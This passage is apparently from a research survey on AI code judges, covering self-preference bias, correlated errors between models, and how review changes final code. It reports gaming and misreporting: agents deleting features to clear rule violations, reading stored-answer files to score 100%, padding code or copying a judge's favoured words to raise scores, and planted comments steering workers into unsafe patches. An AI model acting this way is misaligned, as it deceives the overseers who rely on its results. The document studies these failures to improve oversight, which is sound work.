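Pombal and colleagues also looked for features of the programs that could explain the bias, and found that self-preference was stronger for longer programs. This fits the idea that the bias is worst where the judge has the most trouble checking the code.

Another possible explanation, proposed by Wataoka and colleagues (2024), is that judges prefer text they find predictable, and a model's own output is usually predictable to it. Researchers measure predictability with perplexity, which is low when the model assigns the text a high probability. If predictability were the whole explanation, a judge should treat its own and other models' programs alike when they are equally predictable. But among the most predictable quarter of programs, the ratio was still 1.48. The less predictable groups contained too few of the judges' own programs to give a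 reliable answer.

Self-recognition made a bigger difference. Nine open-weight judge models guessed whether they had written each program. The ratio was 1.88 for their own programs that they recognised and 0.72 for those they didn't. This agrees with what Panickssery and colleagues found for summaries.

A link between recognition and leniency doesn't prove that recognition causes the leniency, because a judge may identify a program as its own on the grounds that the program looks correct. A better test would make the code less recognisable without changing its faults, for example by having another model rename the variables and rewrite the comments. Mahbub and Feng (2025) tried something similar with answers to reading-comprehension questions, using synonyms and paraphrases. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated that experiment with their correction, only one of the three judges, Llama 4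 Scout, still favoured its own answers, by 6.5 points.

### The same patch in a different place

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a model reviews code it has just written in the same conversation, which none of the experiments above show. It kept the code the same and changed only where the code appeared. Each model received an issue from SWE-bench that a weaker model had failed to fix, along with the relevant files, and wrote a patch in one go. It then rated how likely the patch was to be correct. In one condition the model gave the patch and the rating in a single reply, and in another it gave the rating in its next reply. In a third, the user presented the patch in a new conversation, with no sign of who had written it.

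When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, the chance that it rated a random working patch above a random failing one was 99%. This fell to 92% when it rated the patch in the reply after writing it, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. The drop came mainly from higher ratings for failing patches, which are the ones a judge most needs to catch.

The ratings rose mainly when the model really had written the patch. When Khullar and colleagues presented GPT-5's patches to Claude Sonnet 4 as if Claude had written them, the figure stayed at 99%, so the patch's position in the conversation wasn't enough to cause the effect.

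Telling the model who wrote the code made little difference. In a related test by Khullar and colleagues, comments planted in the code instructed the worker to do something unsafe, such as building a database query that attackers can exploit. Models then rated the risk of the patches that followed these instructions. In a new conversation, the average rating typically changed by less than half a point out of ten, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. Adding "another model wrote this" to a judge's prompt is therefore unlikely to help much. When the patch was the model's own earlier reply, however, the model rated it as much less risky, and in one setting it was five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason had no consistent effect.

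Khullar and colleagues also cite an experiment by Tsui and colleagues (2025), in which models corrected errors that came from outside but not identical errors in their own output. The models were clearly able to find such errors, so this is better described as leniency than as a blind spot.

The 99% is much better than any result the judges achieved on the Django patches or in BOBA-Bench, mainly because the task was easier. The failing patches were first attempts that failed the ordinary tests, whereas every Django patch had already passed those. The 99% is also consistent with GPT-5's ratio of 20 on LiveCodeBench, because it measures how well GPT-5 ranks its own patches against each other and would stay the same if GPT-5 rated all of them two points too high. The experiment used a single short exchange, and a worker may be more or less lenient after hours of work on the same code. Khullar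 and colleagues recommend judging code in a new context, which would avoid this leniency, but the model could still repeat its original mistake when judging.

### Mistakes that the model makes again

In *Coding Triangle*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied repeated mistakes on 200 problems from the programming contest site AtCoder by comparing which tests wrong programs passed and failed. The models' wrong programs had much more similar test results than people's, and those from the same model were the most similar. If a model tends to fail on the same inputs each time it solves a problem, it will probably overlook those inputs when it judges a solution.

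The models also wrote test cases, each with an input and an expected output, and judged whether these and the official test cases were correct. The reasoning model QwQ-32B recognised up to 90% of the official ones as correct. When a model judged its own test cases, most of its mistakes were wrong cases that it called correct. A worker that wrote a faulty test would therefore probably approve it on a second look.

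This finding doesn't show whether authorship matters. All the official test cases were correct, so the only wrong cases a model could accept were its own, and it might have been just as lenient with another model's. Zhang and colleagues compared how a model judged its own whole programs and another model's. The judge, DeepSeek-V3, was more likely to call its own solutions correct than QwQ-32B's. But the two models' solutions weren't equally good, so some of that difference may reflect the quality of the solutions.

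DeepSeek-V3 judged its own solutions more accurately on the hardest problems than on those of medium difficulty. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that a model can recognise its own mistakes. The evidence is weak, because most of the solutions to the hardest problems were wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would also have scored well.

Their most useful result for a team that relies on a worker's own tests comes from running the models' programs on two kinds of test. When the model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs, its programs passed up to 40 percentage points more often than on the official tests. When the model wrote only the inputs and a correct reference solution supplied the outputs, the difference was at most five points. The inputs were evidently adequate, and most of the false passes came from expected outputs that contained the same error as the program.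 If the task description gives the expected output for even a few inputs, checking the code against those is safer than letting the model work out the outputs itself.

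## Fresh session or different model: experiments on what makes a judge independent

A judge can be independent of the worker in context, role or model, and each kind of independence removes a different reason the judge might miss a fault.

Reviewing in a fresh session makes the judge's context independent of the worker's. The judge does not read the worker's claims about the code, and it is free of the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found when models rated their own earlier replies.

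Independence of role means that the judge's only job is the verdict. It does not have to finish the task, and it does not work under an agent whose conclusions it is supposed to confirm. This removes deference. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) mentions an earlier pilot in which a verifier and then a director could see the previous stages' conclusions and only agreed with them.

Independence of model removes self-preference and any blind spot that the second model doesn't share.

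None of the three helps when the judge's input is misleading. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports a test of code-review agents that included a faulty condition in Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers. A comment in the code and the description of the change both stated the intended behaviour, but the code did not implement it. Every model endorsed the condition.

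### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

The share of all changes that are wrong and still get past the judge is

$$\text{escaped faults} = \text{worker's error rate} \times \text{chance that the judge accepts those errors}$$

If 20% of a worker's changes are wrong and the judge misses 30% of those, the faulty changes that get through make up 6% of all changes. If the judge misses 70% because it overlooks the same errors as the worker, that share rises to 14%.

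Real rates can be worse. At the false-acceptance rates Cuadron and Gupta measured for Claude Opus 5.5, about 18% of all changes would be faulty but accepted by the judge when Opus judges its own work, and 15% when it judges another model's.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and $\rho$ the correlation between their mistakes, which is 0 if the mistakes are independent:

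$$P(\text{both accept}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap that chance would produce. The second is the extra overlap from shared blind spots.

Suppose that a worker's own final check passes 20% of its faulty drafts, and that a judge would pass 30% of the same drafts. If their mistakes are independent, 6% of the faulty drafts get past both. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.44, 14% do. The judge then misses 70% of the faulty drafts that the worker passed, but still only 30% of all the faulty drafts. A judge can therefore have a low error rate on a general benchmark and still catch few of the faults that a particular worker misses.

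### Nine hundred reviews of planted errors

Song compared several kinds of independence on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6: ten Python functions or classes, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each piece contained five planted errors, 150 in all. Song ran ten kinds of review three times on every piece, for 900 sessions in total. The reviewers were Opus itself and three outside models, of which GPT-5.4 was meant to be the strongest and Gemini 2.5 Flash the lightest.

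F1 here combines the share of planted errors that a review found with the share of its findings that matched a planted error.

| Reviewer | What it had seen | F1 | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Request and work | 32.3% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Work only | 32.1% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Work only | 29.0% | 29.3% |
| Opus, fresh session | Work only | 28.6% | 27.1% |
| Opus, same session | Whole conversation | 27.1% | 28.3% |
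| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Work only | 27.0% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Request and work | 26.8% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Request and work | 24.0% | 20.0% |
| Opus, as a sub-agent | Request and work | 23.8% | 21.8% |
| Opus, same session, second look | Whole conversation and first review | 21.7% | 22.7% |

A fresh session scored 1.5 points higher than review in the same session, but the difference was not statistically significant. It found slightly fewer planted errors but raised fewer other objections. After correction for multiple comparisons, only a second look in the same session differed significantly from a fresh session, and it did worse.

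This benefit is much smaller than the one Khullar and colleagues found, possibly because Song planted the errors. Opus had made them in separate sessions, so they did not come from the session that reviewed the work.

Combining two reviews gave a clearer result. One fresh Opus review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh Opus reviews found 64 (42.7%). All four reviewers saw only the work. Adding a third model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to the Opus and GPT-5.4 pair raised its total to just 58.0%.

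GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a different model, because it was better at finding these errors, or both. Its review found 64 errors by itself, as many as the two Opus reviews combined. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors on the 29 pieces of work where they could be compared with the mixed pair, which found 82. The difference is not significant.

The mixed pair also missed more of the same errors than chance would produce. Opus missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been independent, they would have had about 54 in common, but they had 65, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31.

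Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lightweight outside model, scored no higher than Opus reviewing its own work, with or without the request. Outside models also raised their own kind of false alarm, caused by gaps in their knowledge. A keyword search attributed 187 of their 1,995 unmatched findings to such gaps, and most of these were claims that a feature or tool related to the generating model did not exist.

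On the Python code, the fresh Opus session had the highest F1, at 40.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 37.2% with the request and 29.8% without it. The outside models' advantage came mainly from the tutorials, where all six of their conditions beat all four of Opus's. Each category had ten pieces and the scores have no margins of error, so the Python result is weak evidence for using the same model on code, but it doesn't support preferring an outside one.

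Withholding the requirements might also help a weaker reviewer, possibly because a reviewer without a list of requirements has to examine the work itself. In Song's results, removing the original request raised F1 by 3.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and lowered it by 0.2 for GPT-5.4. Song did not test these differences for significance, and the gain for Flash shrinks to 0.9 points if failed sessions count as reviews that found nothing. A gate could hardly work this way, since it needs the user's request.

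The study has serious weaknesses. It has a single author, who reused the same-model reviews from earlier work. Those records contain no raw model output, so nobody can verify them. Song excluded one complete run of same-session reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files. With that run included, the advantage of a fresh session looks larger.

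An automatic matcher decided which findings counted, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. The work and the answer key were in Korean, but 20 of the 30 fresh-session reviews in the first run were in English, so the matcher may have undercounted the errors those reviews found. The headline comparison also uses an unusually good run. Across all runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of fresh Opus reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%. When Song repeated the comparison on another benchmark's published results, the mixed pair gained only 0.5 points, well within the margin of error.

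### A pilot across providers, and reviews that did not happen

In *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (Xu and Chen, 2026), OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code reviewed each other's answers. The pilot covered 20 turns, each made up of one instruction and the agent's complete answer. The tasks were to analyze a real codebase, for example by locating a bug or identifying missing tests, without changing any code.

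In eight of the 20 turns, the reviewer raised at least one point that would have substantively improved the answer. With so few turns, the underlying rate could be anywhere from 19% to 64%. Claude raised such a point in two of ten reviews of Codex's answers, and Codex did in six of ten reviews of Claude's. The tasks differed between the two directions, and a single Claude model decided which findings mattered, so the results don't show which is the better reviewer. The pilot shows that a second opinion can be useful, but it included no same-model reviews, so a fresh session of the original model might have raised the same points.

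*Gym-Anything* (2026), a project that builds practice environments for agents, compared self-audits with audits by a different model on three applications. For one application, it reports that the different model found three problems that the self-audit had missed. For example, a task description listed a file as being on the desktop when the setup script had put it in another folder.

Xu and Chen's most useful findings concern the software that runs the review. Their system had counted several kinds of failed review as complete:

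- The reviewer received only part of the answer but still replied with a clean verdict. When they reproduced the fault, the old software accepted such a verdict even after delivering 1% of the text.
- Someone cancelled the review while the process was shutting down, and the software recorded it as finished.
- The reviewer's process reported a failure but had already printed a well-formed verdict, which the software accepted.

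Xu and Chen discovered the last fault after collecting 25 observations for a follow-up study. They had not saved each process's exit status and could not tell which reviews the fault had affected, so they set all 25 aside and started again. Another check showed that the model name in the settings did not prove which model had run, so a "cross-model" review might have come from the wrong model.

These faults are dangerous because a gate can treat a failed review as one that raised no objections. Song made a similar mistake, scoring 14 failed calls as reviews that found nothing, but corrected it before the final analysis. A gate should therefore accept a change only after confirming that the intended model received all the material, that its process ended normally, and that it returned a usable verdict. Xu tested only the system they develop, but other review software could easily have the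 same faults.

### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they agreed on the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another with 349 models, such pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

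Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The strongest available model from another company may therefore share more of a strong worker's mistakes than one would expect. Kim and colleagues also used each leading model's answers as an answer key for the others. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own.

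Newer measurements show the same problem in groups of models. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much independent information a panel of judges contains. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$,

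$$\text{effective votes} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Nine judges from seven model families had an average correlation of 0.39 with each other on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. Together they were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges at that correlation could not raise the total above about 2.6. On three sets of these questions, the best single judge matched or beat the whole panel.

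Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate the overlap, because the same tempting wrong option can attract every model, while programs can fail in many more ways. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages and recorded which tests each program failed. They then combined the programs in groups of five by majority vote. Groups from different models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% for groups from a single model.

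The failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. A worker's own tests often miss these cases, so these faults are likely to reach the judge. Unlike Kim and colleagues, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures were less like those of other models. Their twelve models were mostly small or old, so it is unclear whether the best current coding models are becoming more alike.

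*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) shows where some of the overlap comes from. It repeated a 1986 experiment in which people had independently written the same missile-launch program, but used coding agents from several companies instead. The 48 programs that passed an initial test ran on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of these inputs, whereas about 115 such inputs would be expected if failures were independent.

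Programs from different agents often failed on exactly the same inputs. Ron and colleagues compared pairs in which both programs had some failures, and the failures matched exactly in 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent system and in 87 of 158 pairs from different ones. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For a long, thin triangle, the first circle can be much larger. A judge from a different company would still accept the code if it had the same misconception.

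Other failures arose because the specification could be read in two ways. A different model can't reliably fix that, and the person who wrote the specification may have to settle it. Diversity still helped, since combining three programs by majority vote cut average failures per million inputs from 387 to 131.

### A different model or a stronger one

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families on true and false claims. With one method of reading the models' internal states, the average correlation between errors was 0.36 for models in the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. The table uses these correlations in the formula for shared mistakes to compare the two remedies for a worker whose own check passes 20% of its faulty drafts.

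| Judge | Faulty drafts the judge would pass | Correlation | Faulty drafts that get past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 30% | 0.36 | 12.6% |
| Different family, equally good | 30% | 0.26 | 10.8% |
| Same family, stronger | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Different family, stronger | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |

In this example, switching to an equally good judge from another model family helps as much as cutting the original judge's miss rate from 30% to about 23%. But if the new judge misses more than about 38% of the faulty drafts, it lets more faults through than the original judge.

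Changing families had an even smaller measured benefit. When the two models came from the same family, both accepted 9.8% of the false claims, compared with 8.9% when they came from different families. With another way of reading the models, the rates were 8.4% and 8.9%, so different families did slightly worse. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair matters far more than whether its models come from different families. However, these were fixed claims, and a judge may share more errors with a worker when it reads that worker's own output.

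Evidence from agents' work also favours a stronger judge. Cuadron and Gupta found that all ten of their models failed the same 16% of the chains of requests on the first attempt, and that all ten completed another 16%. If the models had failed independently, fewer than one chain would be expected in either group. A stronger model mostly completed the same requests as a weaker one plus some others, and rarely a different set. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), a stronger outside reviewer improved a weaker model's code, while the weaker model's reviews made the stronger one's code worse.

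The best evidence for using a different model is that Cuadron and Gupta's judges were lenient towards their own wrong code. But the GPT models were also stricter with other models' *correct* code, so part of what looks like better error detection was general strictness.

For a team that can run only one review, a capable judge in a fresh session is a better choice than a weak judge from another company. If two models are about equally capable, the one that differs from the worker is the better choice, mainly because it may avoid some of the worker's blind spots and any self-preference. A team with a record of faults its worker missed can get a better answer than these averages provide by showing each candidate judge those faulty changes mixed with correct ones. The team can then count how often each judge accepts the faulty changes, whatever the reason, and how often it rejects the correct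 ones.

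## Whether review makes the final code better

After the judge gives its verdict, someone still has to merge, repair or rewrite the patch, and a repair can break code that worked. Suppose a coding agent has correctly fixed both of Django's username validators, but a judge wrongly reports that names ending in a line break still get through. A human programmer would probably test such a name and reply that the judge is wrong, but the agent may accept the report and start changing the validators.

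To find out whether review helps, researchers have to test the code before and after it. A fix is a program that failed before the review and passes afterwards, and a regression is one that passed before and fails afterwards. Review improves the code only if it produces more fixes than regressions.

### Two models in every pairing

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* counted both for every pairing of Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The models worked at high effort on 116 medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems that were too new to be in their training data. One model wrote a Python program. The reviewer received the problem and the program but could not run anything. It had to return a complete program, either the original or a corrected version.

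| Writer | Reviewer | Passed, of 116 | Fixes | Regressions | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | none | 106 (91.4%) | | | $0.226 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 (91.4%) | 3 | 3 | $0.389 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 96 (82.8%) | 3 | 13 | $0.382 |
| GPT-5.5 | none | 83 (71.6%) | | | $0.190 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 98 (84.5%) | 21 | 6 | $0.312 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 104 (89.7%) | 26 | 5 | $0.443 |

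Either reviewer raised the pass rate of GPT-5.5's programs. Claude's programs did not improve with either reviewer, and their pass rate fell when GPT-5.5 reviewed them. All three changes were statistically significant, though the drop was only barely so.

The final pass rate depended more on the reviewer than on the writer. It was about 90% whenever Claude reviewed and about 84% whenever GPT-5.5 did. We would expect this if the reviewer largely solved the problem again. Claude passed 91.4% without a draft, so there is no sign that GPT-5.5's drafts helped it. GPT-5.5 did benefit from a second pass, scoring 11 to 13 points higher as a reviewer than when it wrote alone.

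The experiment is therefore good evidence that the stronger model should write the final code. It is much weaker evidence of how strong a judge must be, because the reviewer had to return a program and never gave a verdict. If GPT-5.5 had only been able to accept or reject programs, it might have accepted the 13 that it broke, or rejected them and made Claude try again. GPT-5.5 was prompted to look for inefficiencies as well as bugs, which gave it a reason to rewrite working code. In one regression, it replaced a working method for finding the median of a moving window with one that failed.

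The researchers had the impression that the reviewer helped when it repaired one detail and did harm when it started over, but they did not measure this. At least one fix took no programming skill, since Claude only removed formatting marks that had kept the program from loading.

### How many drafts must be wrong

The effect of such a review depends on three rates. If $e$ is the share of drafts that are wrong, $f$ the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer fixes, and $b$ the share of correct drafts that it breaks, then

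$$\text{change in pass rate} = e f - (1-e)\,b$$

Review helps only if the writer's error rate $e$ is greater than $b/(f+b)$, where $f$ is the share of wrong programs the reviewer fixes and $b$ is the share of correct programs it breaks. GPT-5.5 fixed 3 of Claude's 10 wrong programs and broke 13 of the 106 correct ones. At those rates, it would help only a writer that was wrong more than 29% of the time, and Claude was wrong 8.6% of the time. Claude fixed 26 of GPT-5.5's 33 wrong programs and broke 5 of the 83 correct ones, so its review would have helped even if only 8% of the drafts had been wrong. A small $b$ matters a great deal when the writer is good. When Claude reviewed its own programs, it broke under 3% of the correct ones, which was enough to cancel the gain from fixing 30% of the wrong ones.

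Using Claude alone was also the best value. Having Claude review GPT-5.5's drafts cost almost twice as much and solved two fewer problems. Having GPT-5.5 review its own drafts cost 38% more than Claude alone and solved eight fewer. Compared with using GPT-5.5 without review, each additional problem solved cost about $0.94 with self-review, $1.40 with Claude's review, and $0.18 with Claude writing the code and no review.

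These two models happen to cost nearly the same per problem, so replacing the worker added little cost. On a contest problem, a review also costs about as much as writing the program. In a large project, the worker may run for hours and the judge for minutes, which would make review relatively cheaper. Even so, a team with a weak worker should check the price of a stronger one before buying a strong judge.

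Earlier work also found that results depend on how strong the model is. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* cites Olausson and colleagues (2024), who had Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 repair faulty programs. Models that repaired their own code improved it only modestly, because their feedback on it was poor. The largest gains came when a stronger model repaired a weaker one's code, and human debugging helped much more than the models' own feedback. Huang and colleagues (2024) found that models that corrected their own reasoning without an outside check often did worse than before.

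### Agents that edit correct code

The reviewers in that experiment could return a draft unchanged, but agents often edit code that needs no changes. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) had three Claude models review pull requests (proposed changes to a project) and fix any problems they found. Five of the 30 pull requests had no defect, and each model reviewed each of those five in five separate runs. Haiku 4.5 edited the code in 16 of its 25 runs and Sonnet 5.5 in all 25. Fable 5.1, the largest model, edited it in 20 runs and deleted the new feature in the other five.

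Wynter suggests that agents read an instruction to fix any problems as a sign that problems exist. The agents couldn't compile the code or run tests, and apart from the five deletions, Wynter did not test whether the edits did damage. Haiku and Sonnet each still edited the code in 12 of 15 runs when a separate reviewer, GitHub's Copilot, had commented on the same correct changes.

A coding agent whose correct code is rejected is in much the same position as one asked to fix a bug that has already been fixed. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) set up the second situation by applying the official fix for each of 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks before the agent started. Five models changed the working code in 35% to 65% of cases, not counting edits to tests and documentation. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) found rates of 60% to 90% in a smaller test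 of the same kind.

Gloaguen and colleagues then varied the instructions. They also tried 150 tasks where a weaker model's faulty patch was already in place, so the agent did need to change the code.

| Instruction | Correct code left alone, Sonnet 4.6 | Correct code left alone, GPT-5.4 mini | Faulty code left alone, Sonnet 4.6 | Faulty code left alone, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% | 70.7% | 77.3% |
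| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% | 81.3% | 93.6% |

Telling the agent to reproduce the bug helped only if the agent also knew that changing nothing counted as success. But telling agents this also made them leave more faulty code alone. They left faulty code untouched about as often as correct code, so the instruction mostly made them more passive. More reasoning had no significant effect.

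### Complaints about working code

When a judge wrongly rejects code, it usually sends a complaint with the rejection. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) measured how Gemini models respond to mistaken complaints. A simulated user told the agent that working code was wrong, without naming a failing case. On one coding benchmark, four models edited files after 56% to 80% of these complaints.

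Most of those edits did no damage. Figures are reported for two models: the agent broke a working requirement after 5% of the complaints with one and 8% with the other. In a second test, a reviewer objected to one requirement of a finished patch. When the objection was mistaken, four models broke that requirement 9% to 21% of the time.

Bui's remedy is to have the agent write down what it believes about its work, and how sure it is, before it reads the complaint. The agent then defends the parts it has checked and asks which case failed. In the second coding test, this reduced the damage from mistaken complaints to between 0% and 9%. The timing of the notes mattered in a related test on written reports and calculations. After a mistaken complaint, models spoiled 55% of correct drafts without notes, 45% with notes written after the complaint, and 12% with the same notes written before it.

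A team could use this with a judge by having the worker record its checks when it submits the code. The judge would not see the record, so it would still start fresh, and the worker would get the record back with the judge's comments. Bui tested only Gemini models and simulated users, and found that making notes too early could lock in an unfinished draft.

Judges can also reverse their findings in response to complaints. When Bui's models assessed a patch they hadn't written, a bare complaint made them reverse 12.2% of their findings that a requirement was satisfied. With a record made beforehand, they reversed almost none.

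Wrong instructions caused the most destructive edits. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents on projects whose instruction files contradicted the existing code. In 20 of 80 runs, OpenAI's Codex rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Adding one sentence that got the agents to follow the existing code prevented all of these rewrites. A judge that enforces an outdated rule could presumably cause the same damage.

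### Most of what agents write is needed

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, found that agents' patches contain fewer needless edits than their size suggests, which leaves less for a judge to trim. They removed one block of changes at a time from 7,660 successful patches by 18 models and reran the task's tests. On SWE-bench Verified, the typical agent changed 2.3 times as many lines as the human developer, but most of the extra edits were tests and documentation. About 11% of the blocks of code in an average patch were unneeded, slightly less than in the developers' own patches.

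That 11% can do harm, because 89% of the unneeded blocks changed what the program did. The 11% figure is an upper limit, since the tests miss some behaviour that the task requires. With a stricter check, the agents' patches contained more unneeded code than the developers'.

When agents reviewed their own patches for unneeded code, they found 36% of it, and about a third of the blocks they flagged were needed. Deleting every block that could go without failing the agent's own tests or the project's tests removed 67% of the unneeded code, but 11% of the trimmed patches no longer solved the task. A patch therefore needs retesting after deletions suggested by a judge as much as after additions.

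### Repairs that delete the feature

A worker can also respond badly to a justified complaint. In the other 25 of Wynter's pull requests, the new feature broke one or more rules, most of them specific to the project, such as a ban on printing to the console in service code. The quickest way to remove a violation is to delete the file that contains it. Fable 5.1, working alone, removed the feature in 44 of 125 runs. A judge that checked only whether the violation was gone would have passed 80% of Fable's runs, although only 45% of all runs were real repairs.

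Wynter compared agents working alone, agents given Copilot's general review, and agents given findings from a commercial rule checker. The checker identified the location of each violation and the rule it broke, and it also flagged the deletion of a new file. The table shows the share of runs that ended with a real repair that compiled and kept the feature.

| Worker | Alone | With Copilot's review | With the checker's findings |
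|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 32% | 69% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 46% | 90% |
| Fable 5.1 | 45% | not tested | 93% |

Sonnet with the checker's findings cost $0.17 per change, compared with $0.91 for Fable alone. For these defects, having the rule mattered far more than model size. But the comparison favours the checker. Wynter's company sells it, the team that built it also planted the defects, Copilot did not receive the project's rules as special instructions, and only the checker's users got a second attempt.

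The three models removed the feature in 19, 29 and 17 of 125 runs without the complaint about deleted files, and in 7, 2 and 0 with it. Even with the complaint, some agents kept the file but deleted the offending behaviour inside it. A judge should therefore check every repair against both the original request and its own complaint.

Incomplete findings from a checker can make a worker less thorough. One change broke four calls to the same function, and the checker reported only one. In four of five runs, Haiku repaired that call and stopped, although it had fixed all four every time when working alone.

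### Trying again until the judge accepts

Some systems, such as Anthropic's build loop, return failed work to the worker for another attempt. This gives correct work another chance, but it also gives wrong work another chance to get past the judge. If the judge accepts a wrong version with probability $a$, and the worker keeps submitting new wrong versions, then

$$P(\text{accepted within } k \text{ attempts}) = 1-(1-a)^k$$

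With $a = 0.3$ and independent verdicts, the chance that wrong code gets through rises from 30% on the first attempt to 66% by the third. The chance by the third attempt is lower if the judge detects the same fault every time, and higher if its comments help the worker hide the fault.

The judge's comments can help because they show the worker what the judge looks for. The worker can then correct the fault or just change how the code looks. Moon and colleagues found that some judges accepted more wrong programs when a comment in the code said it was correct. A worker could end up adding such comments without intending to deceive, if it keeps whichever version the judge scores higher.

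Automatic prompt optimisers do this systematically. An optimiser is a model that rewrites another model's instructions, has a judge score the result and keeps the higher-scoring version. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running such loops in production. Nine of the ten task sets involved contracts or compliance, and the tenth involved rating code quality. Wahi reports eleven kinds of failure in four groups but lists twelve.

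| Source of the bad score | Failures |
|---|---|
| The judge | It gave tidy code high marks despite serious faults, ranked a stray semicolon above an illegal contract term, failed correct explanations that used unexpected words, and justified scores it had already given |
| The scoring software | It gave unreadable answers a middling score, crashed on correct answers in a new format, and rejected correct quotations that left out some of the text |
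| The reference answers | An import fault reversed some labels, and one test required the agent to flag an ordinary full stop |
| The optimisation | Agents copied stored answers, a prompt adopted the judge's favourite words, and a judge tuned on 15 code directories matched 80% of the reference scores there but only 52% across all 54 |

In the clearest case of learning to please the judge, the optimiser told the agent to begin every explanation with certain terms because the judge favoured them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects. In another case, a reversed label meant that the agent lost marks for correctly reporting missing tax clauses, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. When an optimiser uses the judge's grades to rewrite the agent's instructions, a mistake by the judge can make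 the agent worse at every later task, rather than affecting only the change under review.

The code-quality judge had faults that an optimiser could exploit. It gave a service that leaked memory under heavy use 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1. It also gave 4 to a library that contained live passwords and silently discarded errors, and described the library's error handling as defensive.

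Wahi revised this judge's scoring guide over four rounds without improving its performance. Asking the judge for reasons before the score then raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 43% to 52%, which fits Mahmud's finding on hardware code. The evidence is weak, though, because the new prompt matched the reference scores on only three more of the 54 directories than the original prompt had, and a model had supplied most of those scores.

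Wahi's system now lets mechanical checks overrule the judge's approval, and it keeps a change only if measured results don't get worse. The second rule reversed six changes the judge had approved, including one that cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The system also includes a test that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating. An early set of agents had scored 100% on 47 contract tasks by reading files of stored answers. Agents with the same instructions but no access to those files scored 68%. This evidence comes from one developer's systems and one model family, mostly on small test sets, so it shows that these failures happen but not how often.

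### Training a worker against a judge

The pressure is stronger when the judge's scores change the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour that earned high scores more common. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models, describes the results of training coding models this way with several kinds of judge.

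For web pages, the team first used judges that looked at the source code and screenshots. The models learned to write longer and longer code because length raised the score. A judge that operated the page in a browser did not reward length this way. Models trained with it scored higher on test tasks, and their code stayed about the same length.

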